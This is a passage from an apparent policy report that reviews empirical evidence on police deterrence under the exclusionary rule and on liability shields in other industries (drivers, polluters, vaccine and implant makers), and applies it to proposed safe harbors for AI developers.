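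Those shares imply that the number of dropsy arrests by the Bureau rose only from about 250 to about 310. Most of the increase in the share therefore came from a fall in other arrests, which is consistent with a real reduction in unlawful searches. The figures for uniformed officers are stronger evidence of lying. These officers made slightly more arrests than before, but reported far fewer hidden drugs and more drugs dropped or in plain sight, which led the students to conclude that some of them were lying. Police and prosecutors gave Oaks another explanation, that officers had learned to rush at suspects, hoping they would panic and throw the drugs away.

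Canon thought most researchers had looked for an effect too early. *Mapp* required courts to exclude unlawfully seized evidence, but the Supreme Court spent the rest of the decade deciding which searches were unlawful. In 1969, for example, *Chimel v. California* limited the search of a home during an arrest to the area within the suspect's reach. In the early 1970s, Canon surveyed police departments in cities with more than 100,000 people and found that the share whose policy imposed that limit had risen from 28 percent in 1967–68 to 85 percent. Fourteen departments named *Chimel* as the reason, and another 24 cited court decisions in general.

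Fewer than half of the departments returned the questionnaire, and those that did had an obvious reason to describe their policies as lawful. The result also doesn't show whether departments changed their policies because they feared losing evidence or because the Supreme Court had told them what the law was. A safe harbor removes the fear of a penalty but leaves the law in place, so its effect depends on how much of the change came from each motive.

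### Suppression motions and lost cases

Defendants who think a search was unlawful file a motion to suppress, which asks the judge to exclude the evidence. In *Search and Seizure*, Spiotto (1973) used data on these motions in Chicago to argue that the rule had little effect on police. Judges there granted 87 percent of the motions in a sample of narcotics, gambling and weapons cases from 1969, and 77 percent in 1971. About a third of all defendants in those cases went free as a result. Spiotto also found that defendants were filing more motions than before, and reasoned that the number should have fallen if the rule were deterring unlawful searches.

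These figures are good evidence that unlawful searches were common in Chicago, but weaker evidence about deterrence, because Illinois had adopted the exclusionary rule in the 1920s and there was no recent period without it for comparison. The number of motions also depended on defense lawyers, who were becoming more available to poor defendants. Some vice raids may never have been meant to produce convictions, since critics alleged that the police habitually carried them out in ways that guaranteed the evidence would be suppressed.

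Chicago was also unusual because its prosecutors did not screen out weak cases, whereas those in Washington, D.C., dropped many before a judge saw them. When Canon asked prosecutors and public defenders in 65 cities how often judges granted suppression motions, respondents in three-fifths of the cities said 10 percent of the time or less, and those in only one city said more than half. These were estimates from memory, but prosecutors and defenders gave similar averages despite their opposing interests.

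Later researchers counted the cases prosecutors lost because of the rule. Thomas Davies reviewed this work in 1983 and estimated the loss at between 0.6 and 2.35 percent of felony arrests. Justice White cited that range in *Leon* but wrote that small percentages could still mean a large number of released felons. According to Bandes (2018), most of the exclusions Davies found were in drug cases, and courts excluded very little evidence in cases of violent crime.

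Davies's figures are more useful for judging how many cases prosecutors lose because of the rule than for judging whether it deters unlawful searches. We would expect a low rate of lost cases if the rule worked and police searched lawfully. But the rate would also be low if officers lied successfully, if judges were reluctant to free guilty people, or if most unlawful searches never led to a prosecution.

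### Warrants before and after *Leon*

Uchida, Bynum and colleagues (1988), in *Acting in Good Faith*, came closest to testing a good-faith exception directly. They collected all 2,115 search warrant applications that police in seven unnamed cities made from January to March 1984, a few months before *Leon*, and in the same months of 1985. They also followed the cases through the courts, interviewed 187 police officers, prosecutors, judges and defense lawyers, and telephoned officials in 30 more cities.

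The *Leon* dissenters predicted that officers would submit weaker warrant applications and look for lenient judges. Uchida and colleagues found no change attributable to the decision in how police prepared applications. Overall, officers corroborated tips from confidential informants about as often as before. Warrants rose by half in what the researchers called Border City, but detectives there attributed the increase to new narcotics "street teams" that the department created in mid-1984.

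Police in every city could say which judges were lenient and which were strict, but the records did not show whether they chose the lenient ones more often after *Leon*. Some detectives took important cases to a strict judge because a thorough review made a conviction more secure. The desire to win a case gave those detectives some of the incentive for care that the dissenters expected only the exclusionary rule to provide.

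The legal change differed among the seven cities because state courts may give defendants more protection than the Supreme Court does. Only Border City and Hill City were in a state whose highest court had adopted the good-faith exception. The state courts whose rulings bound Plains City and Forest City had not adopted it and seemed unlikely to.

| City | State law on the exception | Change in number of warrants | Defendants who won suppression, 1984 | Defendants who won suppression, 1985 |
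|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border City | Adopted | Up 50% | 0 of 128 | 0 of 103 |
| Hill City | Adopted | Little change | 0 of 64 | 0 of 59 |
| Mountain City | Partly adopted by statute | Increase | 0 of 22 | 0 of 39 |
| River City | Undecided | Little change | 3 of 73 | 3 of 81 |
| Harbor City | Undecided | Little change | 0 of 217 | 1 of 201 |
| Plains City | Not adopted | Up 40% | 2 of 88 | 2 of 112 |
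| Forest City | Not adopted | Down 8% | 2 of 76 | 0 of 47 |

The useful comparison is therefore between two cities with the exception and two without it. In each pair, warrants rose sharply in one city and changed little in the other. This shows no sign that *Leon* had an effect, but four cities are far too few to rule out an effect.

A larger problem is that judges rarely suppressed evidence obtained with warrants even before *Leon*. In the two cities where the exception clearly applied, they suppressed evidence for no defendants in the 1984 sample. Across all seven cities, they did so for 7 of 668 defendants in 1984 and 6 of 642 in 1985, or about 1 percent each year. It would therefore be surprising if removing this penalty had changed officers' behavior much within a year.

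Suppression could have been rare even if the warrants were weak. An earlier study of the same cities by the National Center for State Courts found that judges spent a median of two minutes and twelve seconds on each application. About 11 percent of the judges saw their job as giving formal approval to what the police had reasonably decided to do. Uchida and colleagues found only one rejected application on file, although police usually destroyed or rewrote the ones that judges turned down.

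Suppression rates are also a misleading measure of care once a good-faith exception exists. The exception excuses some defective warrants, so the rate could stay the same or fall even while officers became more careless. A better test would be to have lawyers grade the applications from both years without knowing which came before *Leon*. The check on informants came closer to such a test, because corroborating a tip is investigative work that an officer might skip.

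The researchers noted that they had measured an early response. Only about a third of the police officers in the telephone survey were very familiar with *Leon*, and another third hardly knew what it meant. The Supreme Court had also relaxed the test for probable cause in 1983, which might instead explain any increase in warrants. Prosecutors responded more quickly, and some said they now felt confident enough to accept cases they would once have declined. If that attitude spread, officers would hear fewer complaints about weak searches, but the court records did not yet show this effect.

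### Crime rates as indirect evidence

Economists studied the question indirectly, by asking whether the rule led to more crime. Atkins and Rubin (2003), in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, compared 24 states that had adopted the exclusionary rule before *Mapp* with 24 that had not. After 1961, crime rose more in the states where the rule was new. The estimated increases ranged from about 4 percent for larceny to 18 percent for assault, and the effect was greatest in smaller cities. Atkins and Rubin attribute the increases to *Mapp* making searches more burdensome for the police, who then relied on them less.

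If this is right, the exclusionary rule changed police behavior substantially, which conflicts with the older criticism that it frees guilty people without restraining the police. Opponents of the rule can argue that it deters too little or that it deters too much, but evidence for one claim counts against the other.

Crime rates are an indirect measure of police conduct, however. The rule could have raised crime without changing how police searched, because courts would have released some offenders who then committed more crimes. Police might also have given up lawful searches out of caution, which is a much less welcome effect than giving up unlawful ones. We cannot tell from a rise in assaults which of these happened. The crime figures also depend on the police, who may have started recording more of the offenses that people reported.

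The comparison also depends on how well the two groups of states match. The states without the rule included New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio, whose old industrial cities had their own problems in the 1960s. An economist can subtract differences that stay constant, but not a local trend that began at about the same time as *Mapp*. It is also odd that the largest increase was in assault, which prosecutors often prove through witnesses, since Oaks found that disputes over searches were concentrated in narcotics, weapons and gambling cases. Fewer searches for weapons might explain some of the increase in assault, but the crime figures do not establish the connection.

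### What officers and court officials reported

For *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence* (1987), Orfield interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers. They generally knew when a court had suppressed their evidence and understood why. They said they used warrants more often and took more care when they wanted a conviction, and they attributed changes in training and supervision to the exclusionary rule. Most wanted to keep the rule.

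This is nearly the opposite of what Spiotto inferred about the same police force. The difference may be partly due to the roughly fifteen years between the court samples and the interviews. Orfield also spoke to specialists whose work depended on building cases that would succeed in court, whereas the earlier samples included gambling and weapons arrests by officers who may have cared less about the outcome. Officers also have good reason to present themselves as careful when talking to a researcher.

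For a study published in 1992, Orfield interviewed Chicago judges, prosecutors and public defenders. They too believed that the rule deterred unlawful searches, but they also reported that police lied in court to avoid suppression. Some said that judges knowingly accepted the lies, especially in cases that attracted publicity. An officer who feared exclusion could therefore search more carefully or lie in court. The New York arrest reports had suggested both responses a generation earlier.

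Deterrence also requires officers to know what the law forbids. In *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, Heffernan and Lovely (1991) gave police officers written scenarios and asked whether each search was legal and what they would do. The officers' answers about the law were only somewhat better than guesses. Most said they would obey the law as they understood it, but a minority said they would make a search they believed was illegal. Officers' answers about hypothetical searches may differ from what they do on duty.

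Those results give some support to both sides of the argument over good faith. Many unlawful searches probably come from honest confusion, which no penalty can deter at the moment of the search. But confusion on that scale also suggests poor training, and a department that keeps losing evidence has an incentive to improve it. An exception that excused every sincere mistake would remove that incentive. The objective test in *Leon* preserves some of the incentive, but judges have to decide how much training to expect when most officers know so little.

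### Searches that never reach a court

All the court-based studies miss searches that lead to no prosecution. Gould and Mastrofski (2004), in *Suspect Searches*, avoided this problem by using direct observations of police at work in a medium-sized American city. They judged each search against constitutional standards and conservatively estimated that 30 percent of the 115 searches were unconstitutional. Among stop-and-frisk searches, in which an officer briefly detains someone and pats them down for weapons, the figure was 46 percent.

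Harcourt's *Unconstitutional Police Searches and Collective Responsibility* reports that the vast majority of the unconstitutional searches led to no arrest, charge or citation. No judge would ever have reviewed those searches. Harcourt also notes that 84 percent of the searches involved African-American suspects, so the people searched were far from a random sample of the city. In a published response, *Stops, Frisks, Searches and the Constitution*, Fyfe (2004) called the 30 percent figure atrocious.

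Suppression rates in court records leave out searches that don't lead to charges. Suppose officers unlawfully search 100 people and find drugs on 10. Prosecutors charge those 10, and judges suppress the evidence against 5. The suppression rate is 50 percent, which looks like vigorous enforcement, but the officers have lost evidence in only 5 of 100 searches and lost nothing by searching the 90 people who had no drugs. Judges also see only the searches in which the officer's suspicion proved correct, which may make unlawful searches seem more reasonable than they usually are.

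The observations do not measure deterrence, because they have no comparison group. Every American city has been subject to the exclusionary rule since 1961, and nobody knows how many of the searches in this city would have been unlawful without it. The sample is also small and comes from a single department. Officers who knew a researcher was watching probably behaved better than usual, so the true rate of unlawful searches was probably higher than 30 percent.

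Older fieldwork helps explain why these searches continue. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick spent long periods with a city police force in the early 1960s and found that compliance depended on how much officers cared about the conviction. Wayne LaFave, who reported on arrest practices in three states in the 1950s, concluded that the rule could not deter police who did not want to prosecute. An officer who only wants to seize a gun or intimidate a gambler has already done so by the time a judge excludes the evidence.

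Court records, interviews and direct observation all suggest that the threat of exclusion deters police best when they want a conviction, and hardly at all when they want something else. Findings from the different study designs are most consistent on this point. Tort damages do not have this weakness, but undetected violations are still a problem, because a safety test that a developer skips will usually go unnoticed unless someone is hurt.

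### Changing officers and changing departments

Justice Brennan's dissent in *Leon* argued that the exclusionary rule deters mainly by changing how police departments train officers and set procedures. Researchers call this institutional or systemic deterrence, as distinct from deterring an individual officer who is deciding whether to enter a building. The evidence for institutional deterrence is considerably better than the evidence for individual deterrence.

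Some of that evidence is historical. Bandes writes that there is reason to think police received no training in search and seizure before the threat of exclusion. Oaks, a critic of the rule, found some evidence that training was more extensive in places that had the rule, though not enough for a firm conclusion. LaFave credited the rule with making police more aware of constitutional requirements, partly because it gave courts frequent occasions to explain them. The growth in warrants and the policy changes after *Chimel* fit this account.

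The exclusionary rule can deter police departments even if courts miss most violations. A police chief who loses one major case can order a change that affects thousands of later searches, including those that no judge will see. Departments may have adopted better rules that officers followed only some of the time, which would explain why Canon found large changes in written policy while studies of individual searches found widespread violations.

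The seven-city study suggests that much depends on how a police department is managed. Detectives in Plains City could discuss *Leon* and its implications in detail, even though it did not apply there, because their chief had emphasized warrants for years and circulated regular legal updates. In Forest City, where it did not apply either, the chief and the legal officer understood the case but the detectives did not. Uchida and colleagues traced the main changes in the number of warrants to local decisions, such as a chief's long-standing policy or the creation of a narcotics squad, which had a more visible influence than *Leon*.

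A safe harbor's effect on deterrence depends on whether managers would still make such decisions once the penalty was gone. The police studies cannot show this, because *Leon* left most of the penalty in place. A department could still lose evidence from warrantless searches and from warrants that a well-trained officer should have recognized as defective, so it still had reasons to train officers.

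### Damages in place of exclusion

The best-known critics of the exclusionary rule thought that exclusion was the wrong penalty, but they did not conclude that police are impossible to deter. Oaks wanted to replace exclusion with a practical right to sue the offending officers or their employers. Paul Rubin, one of the economists who linked *Mapp* to higher crime, proposed that police pay civil damages for misconduct, according to Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages* (2009). Their work therefore gives little support to a safe harbor for AI developers, because it would take away damages, the penalty they preferred.

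The evidence that damages deter police better than excluding evidence does is weak. Oaks pointed to Toronto, where officials insisted that police took the search rules seriously even though courts admitted unlawfully obtained evidence. Ontario law made a city's police chief personally liable for wrongs that members of the force committed on duty. But Oaks relied mainly on brief conversations with police, prosecutors and a judge, and thought that strict internal discipline and close supervision by prosecutors might also explain the difference. When Canon interviewed police and defense lawyers in Vancouver in 1973, they agreed that police violated people's rights to some degree, but none of them could remember a recent successful suit.

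The narcotics officers whom Orfield interviewed preferred exclusion to this proposal because they feared that personal liability would make officers afraid to carry out searches that they ought to make. They had not experienced such a rule, but their preference suggests that they expected damages to deter more strongly than exclusion did. It also supports the worry that liability can discourage useful activity, although a developer's engineers, unlike officers under the proposal, would seldom have to pay personally.

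### How much a missing effect proves

Oaks wrote that the data gave little support to the claim that the rule discouraged unlawful searches, but fell short of establishing that it did not. Chief Justice Warren Burger was less careful in a 1971 dissent, where he observed that no empirical evidence showed that the rule deterred police and argued for replacing it. His argument put the burden of proof on the rule's defenders. Blackmun's remark in *Leon* put it on the other side, since the exception would stand until someone showed that it had done harm.

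When the evidence is this weak, the result depends largely on which side bears the burden of proof, and neither side could easily have met it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in unconstitutional searches from 35 percent to 30 percent, researchers would have to observe about 1,400 searches under each rule. Gould and Mastrofski had 115 in total. Even a fall that small would mean 500 fewer unlawful searches a year in a city where police search 10,000 people annually.

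Another reason for caution is that the studies may have looked for changes too soon. Canon compared the early studies of *Mapp* with a hypothetical study of school desegregation in 1955 or 1956, which would have found that the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools had no effect. Large organizations take years to change their habits, so early studies of *Leon* could also have missed its effects. If police needed a decade to develop careful warrant procedures, they would probably not abandon them within a year of learning that the penalty for a bad warrant was smaller. Any decline in care would more likely appear as experienced officers retired and departments spent less on training their replacements.

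The studies' failure to find an effect makes very large and sudden effects unlikely in the places they covered. If the exclusionary rule had transformed police behavior everywhere, Cincinnati's narcotics arrests would probably have shown some sign of it. If *Leon* had immediately led to reckless warrant applications, Uchida and colleagues would have had a fair chance of noticing. The studies don't rule out moderate or slow effects, or effects on searches that nobody recorded.

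### The record on the exception itself

The direct evidence on the good-faith exception is much narrower than the debate about it. Uchida and colleagues reviewed state court decisions up to April 1988 and found that the highest courts of 14 states and the District of Columbia appeared to have adopted the exception and that five states had rejected it. Even courts that had adopted it seldom used it to admit evidence obtained under an invalid warrant. In cases that resembled *Leon*, they mostly found good faith when they also found that the search had been lawful. The exception had changed few outcomes by then, which is another reason it would not have changed police work much.

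The exception has since grown well beyond warrants. In *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, Tokson and Gentithes (2025) studied its modern use and argue that it now blocks any meaningful remedy for several core violations of the Fourth Amendment. They also find that it motivates judges to avoid difficult constitutional questions and shields discretionary police decisions from review. Their evidence is about what courts do and does not measure whether police search less carefully, but it makes a loss of deterrence more plausible because police now risk less when they make a mistake.

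Supporters of an AI safe harbor could reasonably cite the seven-city study for the limited claim that protecting people who rely on a neutral official's approval may do little immediate damage if penalties were already rare and other reasons for care remain. The study offers much less support for protecting an organization's own judgment. Police and prosecutors in the study expected a good-faith exception to matter most for searches without a warrant, where no judge reviews the officer's decision beforehand, and they thought most of the evidence courts excluded came from those searches. A developer that follows its own protocol, like an officer without a warrant, has no neutral official's approval to rely on.

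## Before-and-after studies of liability shields in other industries

Studies of other industries are closer to the AI case than the police studies are, because the penalty is money damages. American legislators or courts have limited the liability of drivers, factory owners, hospitals and vaccine makers, and economists have used these limits to measure how liability affects safety. They usually compare changes among people or companies that gained protection with changes among similar ones that did not, and attribute any difference to the law. Traffic deaths and toxic waste increased when liability fell, but researchers detected no such harm from shields for military hospitals and vaccine makers.

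### Drivers under no-fault insurance

By 1975, 16 American states had adopted no-fault systems, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. Victims in those states could sue only if their losses passed a threshold. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimated from state records for 1970 to 1998 that these limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. Across the whole country, that would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year.

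Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and insurance can itself make drivers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia therefore compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but kept ordinary lawsuits. They also found more deaths where the threshold for suing was higher, as we would expect if the loss of liability was the cause.

The estimate is still uncertain. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. That window had far fewer observations, but a comparison over decades is more exposed to other changes, such as stricter enforcement against drunk driving. Earlier researchers also disagreed. One found that no-fault laws increased deaths, two others reran that analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and several found no significant effect.

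Their estimate that deaths rise by 2 percent for each percentage point of motorists who become insured also looks too large. Compulsory insurance laws reduced the uninsured share by about 2.4 points, which implies nearly 5 percent more deaths. If the newly insured had previously caused an average share of deaths, they would have had to become three times as dangerous to account for that increase. Uninsured drivers may already be riskier than average, but the implied change in their driving is still hard to believe.

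If the 6 percent figure is roughly right, it suggests that other motives cannot fully replace liability. Drivers risk their own lives and face traffic police, yet they apparently became less careful when lawsuits were less likely. An AI developer that fears bad publicity may also become less careful once it has immunity.

Deaths rose under no-fault laws even though families could generally still sue over a death, probably because the same habits prevent minor and fatal crashes. SB 3444, the stalled Illinois bill, would instead have removed liability for the largest disasters and kept it for smaller harms. Liability for smaller harms would still encourage precautions that also prevent disasters, such as monitoring what autonomous agents do. But it would do little to encourage testing whether a model can help make nerve agents, because such testing prevents almost no everyday harm.

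### Parent companies and toxic waste

The federal Superfund law makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay to clean them up. The average cleanup costs about $43 million, and some claims have exceeded $1 billion, which can be far more than the company running the site is worth. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when a parent company had to pay if its subsidiary could not. Seven held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. The others generally required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Parents gained protection in the parts of the country where courts had used those tests, while little changed elsewhere.

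Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. Many parent companies owned plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare plants with the same owner and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the other plants. Plants without a parent company showed no such increase, which makes a regional cause such as a local economic boom less likely. The exact percentage is uncertain because about 85 percent of the records showed no ground releases and companies reported the figures themselves.

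The affected plants seem to have saved money by doing less to prevent pollution. They made 15 to 17 percent fewer process improvements that would have reduced it. Their output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution did not come from higher production. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals. The increase was concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, as Shavell's work on judgment-proof companies would predict.

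Throughout the period, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated waste disposal at working plants under a separate law. Akey and Appel argue that this was an imperfect substitute for liability, because regulators have incomplete information and the agency's cleanup orders under that law mostly reached solvent companies that were still operating. The result suggests that legislators may not be able to rely on existing rules to replace the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

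The closest AI parallel is a large company that develops a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets. A safe harbor is a looser parallel because *Bestfoods* protected parent companies without requiring any safety work in return. The ruling is better evidence about precautions that a safe harbor doesn't require, because a developer would have no more legal reason to take them than the parents had to improve their plants.

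A 2001 Texas law did the opposite of a liability shield by requiring oil and gas producers to buy insurance against environmental damage that their own assets might not cover. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that small producers extracted less and had substantially better environmental outcomes after the change. *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study by its publisher, the American Economic Association, shows that violations of water-protection rules fell among small producers and stayed level among large ones, which could already pay for the damage they caused.

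Some of the improvement came about because the small drillers with the worst records left the market and larger firms with better records took over most of the production. A similar requirement for AI developers might also drive out small companies, which critics would call a loss of competition. In Texas, though, Boomhower found that the lost production was high-cost and may have done society more harm than it was worth. Insurers there could base premiums on each driller's history, but there is no comparable history of AI catastrophes, so insurers might charge careful and careless developers much the same price.

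Companies can also transfer a liability to a poorer company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American producers often transfer low-earning wells to companies with lower revenue, which are less likely to seal them. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, put Texas's cleanup bill for wells that nobody has paid to seal at a record $202 million. An AI developer could similarly sell an old model to a company with few assets, so a liability or insurance rule should specify who remains responsible after a sale.

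### Military patients who could not sue

A 1950 Supreme Court decision generally barred active-duty members of the US armed forces from suing over malpractice by military doctors. Their spouses and children could sue the government over care in military hospitals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* explains. Both groups could sue over care in civilian hospitals.

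Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used the closure of military hospitals to separate the effect of liability from other differences between patients. When a base hospital closed, its patients often had to go to civilian hospitals. Service members who moved gained the right to sue, while their relatives already had it. If treatment changed more for service members than for relatives, liability was a plausible cause. The researchers found "suggestive evidence" that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attributed much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests.

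This is good evidence that liability can lead to precautions of little value. Developers afraid of lawsuits might likewise run tests mainly to have something to show a jury. But the saving was modest, and a study can miss harm that is rare or slow to appear. Doctors also have reasons to be careful that an AI developer may lack, including a license they can lose and a patient in front of them.

When a service member's relative sued, the defendant was the government, so the military doctor did not have to pay. Yet treatment apparently depended on whether the patient could sue. This supports Justice Brennan's argument in *Leon* that penalties work through organizations, and it suggests that a developer's engineers would respond to liability even though they would not pay damages themselves.

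### Vaccine makers and the Food and Drug Administration

In the early 1980s, parents began suing over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which they blamed for neurological injuries in children. A similar vaccine without the pertussis component drew few lawsuits. The two had cost almost the same in 1975, but by 1986 the vaccine without pertussis cost just over 4 percent as much as the other, although the pertussis component cost very little to produce. Congress feared that manufacturers would stop making vaccines, so it created a compensation program that began in October 1988. A tax on each dose pays for the program, and injured people must apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer.

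Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010) found in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that the inflation-adjusted price of the pertussis vaccine, excluding tax, fell by 34 percent after the liability shield took effect. Vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, which also carried high liability costs, became cheaper too. Prices of two vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits stayed level or rose. The comparison strongly suggests that liability had been raising prices.

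The evidence on safety is much weaker. A comparison found 15.4 reported adverse events per 100,000 doses for vaccines introduced before the program and 9.3 for those introduced later, a difference that was not statistically significant. These were different vaccines against different diseases. Manufacturers, doctors and patients submitted the reports, and nobody checked whether the vaccine had caused the problem. The reporting system began only in 1990, after the shield took effect, so its data cannot show whether any one vaccine became more or less safe.

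Philipson and colleagues also explain why a shield might do no harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires extensive trials before a company can sell a drug or vaccine. If the FDA already requires more testing than the threat of lawsuits would produce, liability adds no safety and acts like a tax on the product. They note that manufacturers seldom run more trials than the agency requires, which fits this account. They limit the argument to activities that a regulator oversees and would keep liability for fraud.

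The argument is vulnerable because a review before sale can miss dangers that emerge only in wider use. The FDA had approved the painkiller Vioxx, but its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 and later agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement with patients who had suffered heart attacks or strokes. The economic model is also about harm to consumers, who benefit when a regulator verifies that the product they are buying is safe, but many victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought or used the AI model.

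Vaccine makers received liability protection under a program that still gave injured people a source of payment. Compensated claims under the program averaged about $1 million in 2008 dollars, compared with about $420,000 for vaccine injuries in the early 1980s. SB 3444 created no compensation fund for victims and did not require an official to approve the model. The vaccine program therefore supports combining approval, compensation and limited liability more than it supports immunity alone.

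### Suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

The best evidence for Dean Ball's worry that liability will keep useful AI off the market comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with the devices. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had enough money to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. A growing number of suppliers stopped selling materials for implants of any kind, including ones that had not failed.

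Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not drive the result. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices after 1990. Foreign inventors, who could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers, did not cut back in the same way, which suggests that the main cause was a shortage of materials and not a loss of demand for implants. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, perhaps by half, although that estimate is less precise.

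DuPont's own research on polymers did not decline. Implants were a small part of the large suppliers' sales, so leaving that market cost them little. Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not subtract the harm from injuries that some of those devices would have caused, so we cannot say how much worse off patients were overall.

In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which shielded suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo describe this part of their analysis as only illustrative, and other changes in the industry could have contributed to the recovery during such a long delay. The evidence that the shield restored supply is much weaker than the evidence that liability had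 cut it off.

The researchers expect the same problem in AI and robotics, where large suppliers may serve many small companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. For example, a frontier developer might refuse to sell to medical start-ups if it had to pay for their mistakes. But the polymer suppliers did not know enough to judge each implant, whereas a frontier developer designs the model, can test it, and can often watch how customers use it. It therefore resembles the implant maker Vitek as well as the supplier DuPont, and Congress left implant makers liable. The episode supports shielding a developer from liability for a specialized customer's errors, but gives little support for shielding it from liability for its own.

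Liability also doesn't usually seem to suppress innovation. Galasso and Luo discuss an earlier study of large American companies in the 1980s, which found that those that paid more for liability insurance also spent more on research. In their own earlier work, they found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, which suggests that doctors who fear lawsuits create a market for safer equipment. Liability seems most likely to reduce supply when a company has to pay for the whole loss from a product it gains little from and has little control over.

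### Lawsuits against device makers

A later study by the same economists, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading device manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon afterward, the decline did not spread to other types of device, and patenting did not slow.

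Devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. This finding fits poorly with the theory that liability adds nothing where the FDA already checks safety. Lawsuits tend to follow unusually bad devices, so the next ones might have been safer anyway. But Galasso and Luo also found evidence in the text of patents that companies were working more on safety.

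The study also covers a shield that closely resembles a safe harbor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review were protected from lawsuits under state law. Lawsuits over those devices then declined. If lawsuits lead companies to make safer devices, the ruling may have made devices somewhat less safe, even under a strong regulator. The decline in lawsuits does not show whether this happened, because the claims that companies avoided may have had little merit.

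Public information about injuries also strongly affects whether lawsuits follow, as Galasso and Luo showed by studying an FDA database that the agency did not disclose. Between 1999 and 2019, the database collected reports of problems with about 100 types of medical device. An AI law that kept incident reports confidential could therefore weaken liability without granting anyone immunity.

### Whether a strong regulator explains the difference

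| Study | Change in liability | Existing checks on safety | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Dehejia | Lower for drivers | Licensing and traffic police | Deaths up about 6% |
| Akey and Appel | Lower for parent companies | EPA rules for working plants | Ground releases up 5–9% |
| Boomhower | Higher for small oil and gas producers | State environmental rules | Better environmental outcomes, less production |
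| Frakes and Gruber | None toward active-duty patients in military hospitals | Professional standards | Spending down 5%, no measurable harm |
| Philipson and colleagues | Lower for vaccine makers | FDA approval before sale | Price down 34%, no detected loss of safety |
| Galasso and Luo on implants | Higher for material suppliers | FDA review of finished devices | Patents down 36% |
| Galasso and Luo on lawsuits | Active litigation against device makers | FDA review of devices | Applications down about 40%, later devices safer |

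The results partly fit Shavell's argument that liability matters most where regulation leaves gaps. The FDA examines each vaccine before anyone can sell it, and researchers found no harm from the vaccine shield. Lower liability led to more harm from driving and from factories, where nobody approves each car trip and the EPA could not watch every decision about equipment. Military hospitals fit less well, since no official approves each treatment in advance, though doctors answer to professional bodies.

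The pattern may also reflect what researchers could measure. Cohen and Dehejia counted traffic deaths, and Akey and Appel had reports for individual plants and chemicals. The vaccine researchers had such poor data that they could easily have missed an increase in harm as large as the one Cohen and Dehejia found.

Another possible explanation is that doctors and vaccine makers harm their own patients and customers, who may go elsewhere or complain, whereas polluters mostly harm strangers. There are too few cases to separate these explanations, but both count against a broad AI safe harbor, because an AI-assisted attack would mostly hurt strangers and American developers do not face a regulator like the FDA. None of the enacted state frontier laws requires official approval before a model's release. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would bring AI closer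 to the vaccine case, but only for dangers that government examiners knew how to test for.

Except in *Riegel*, companies in these studies did not have to do safety work to earn protection. The data-breach laws in Ohio and Utah do require it, which makes them a closer match to the AI proposals. To find out whether such laws improve security, researchers have to measure successful attacks, since a company can adopt a recognized security program on paper and change little else. Counts of reported breaches can also mislead, because a company with better monitoring will discover more of them. Similarly, studies of laws that protect doctors who follow clinical guidelines have to measure not only whether doctors followed the guidelines more often but also what happened to patients, including those whose condition the guidelines did not fit.

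### Rare and very large accidents

None of these studies measured how a shield affects disasters that happen decades apart, and no study of AI accidents could do so soon. In the earlier economic example, a safe harbor doubled a solvent developer's risk from 0.5 to 1.0 percent per model. Researchers would need to observe about 4,700 releases under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change from accidents alone. They would do better to measure precautions, such as how much developers test or how often they delay a release to fix a problem.

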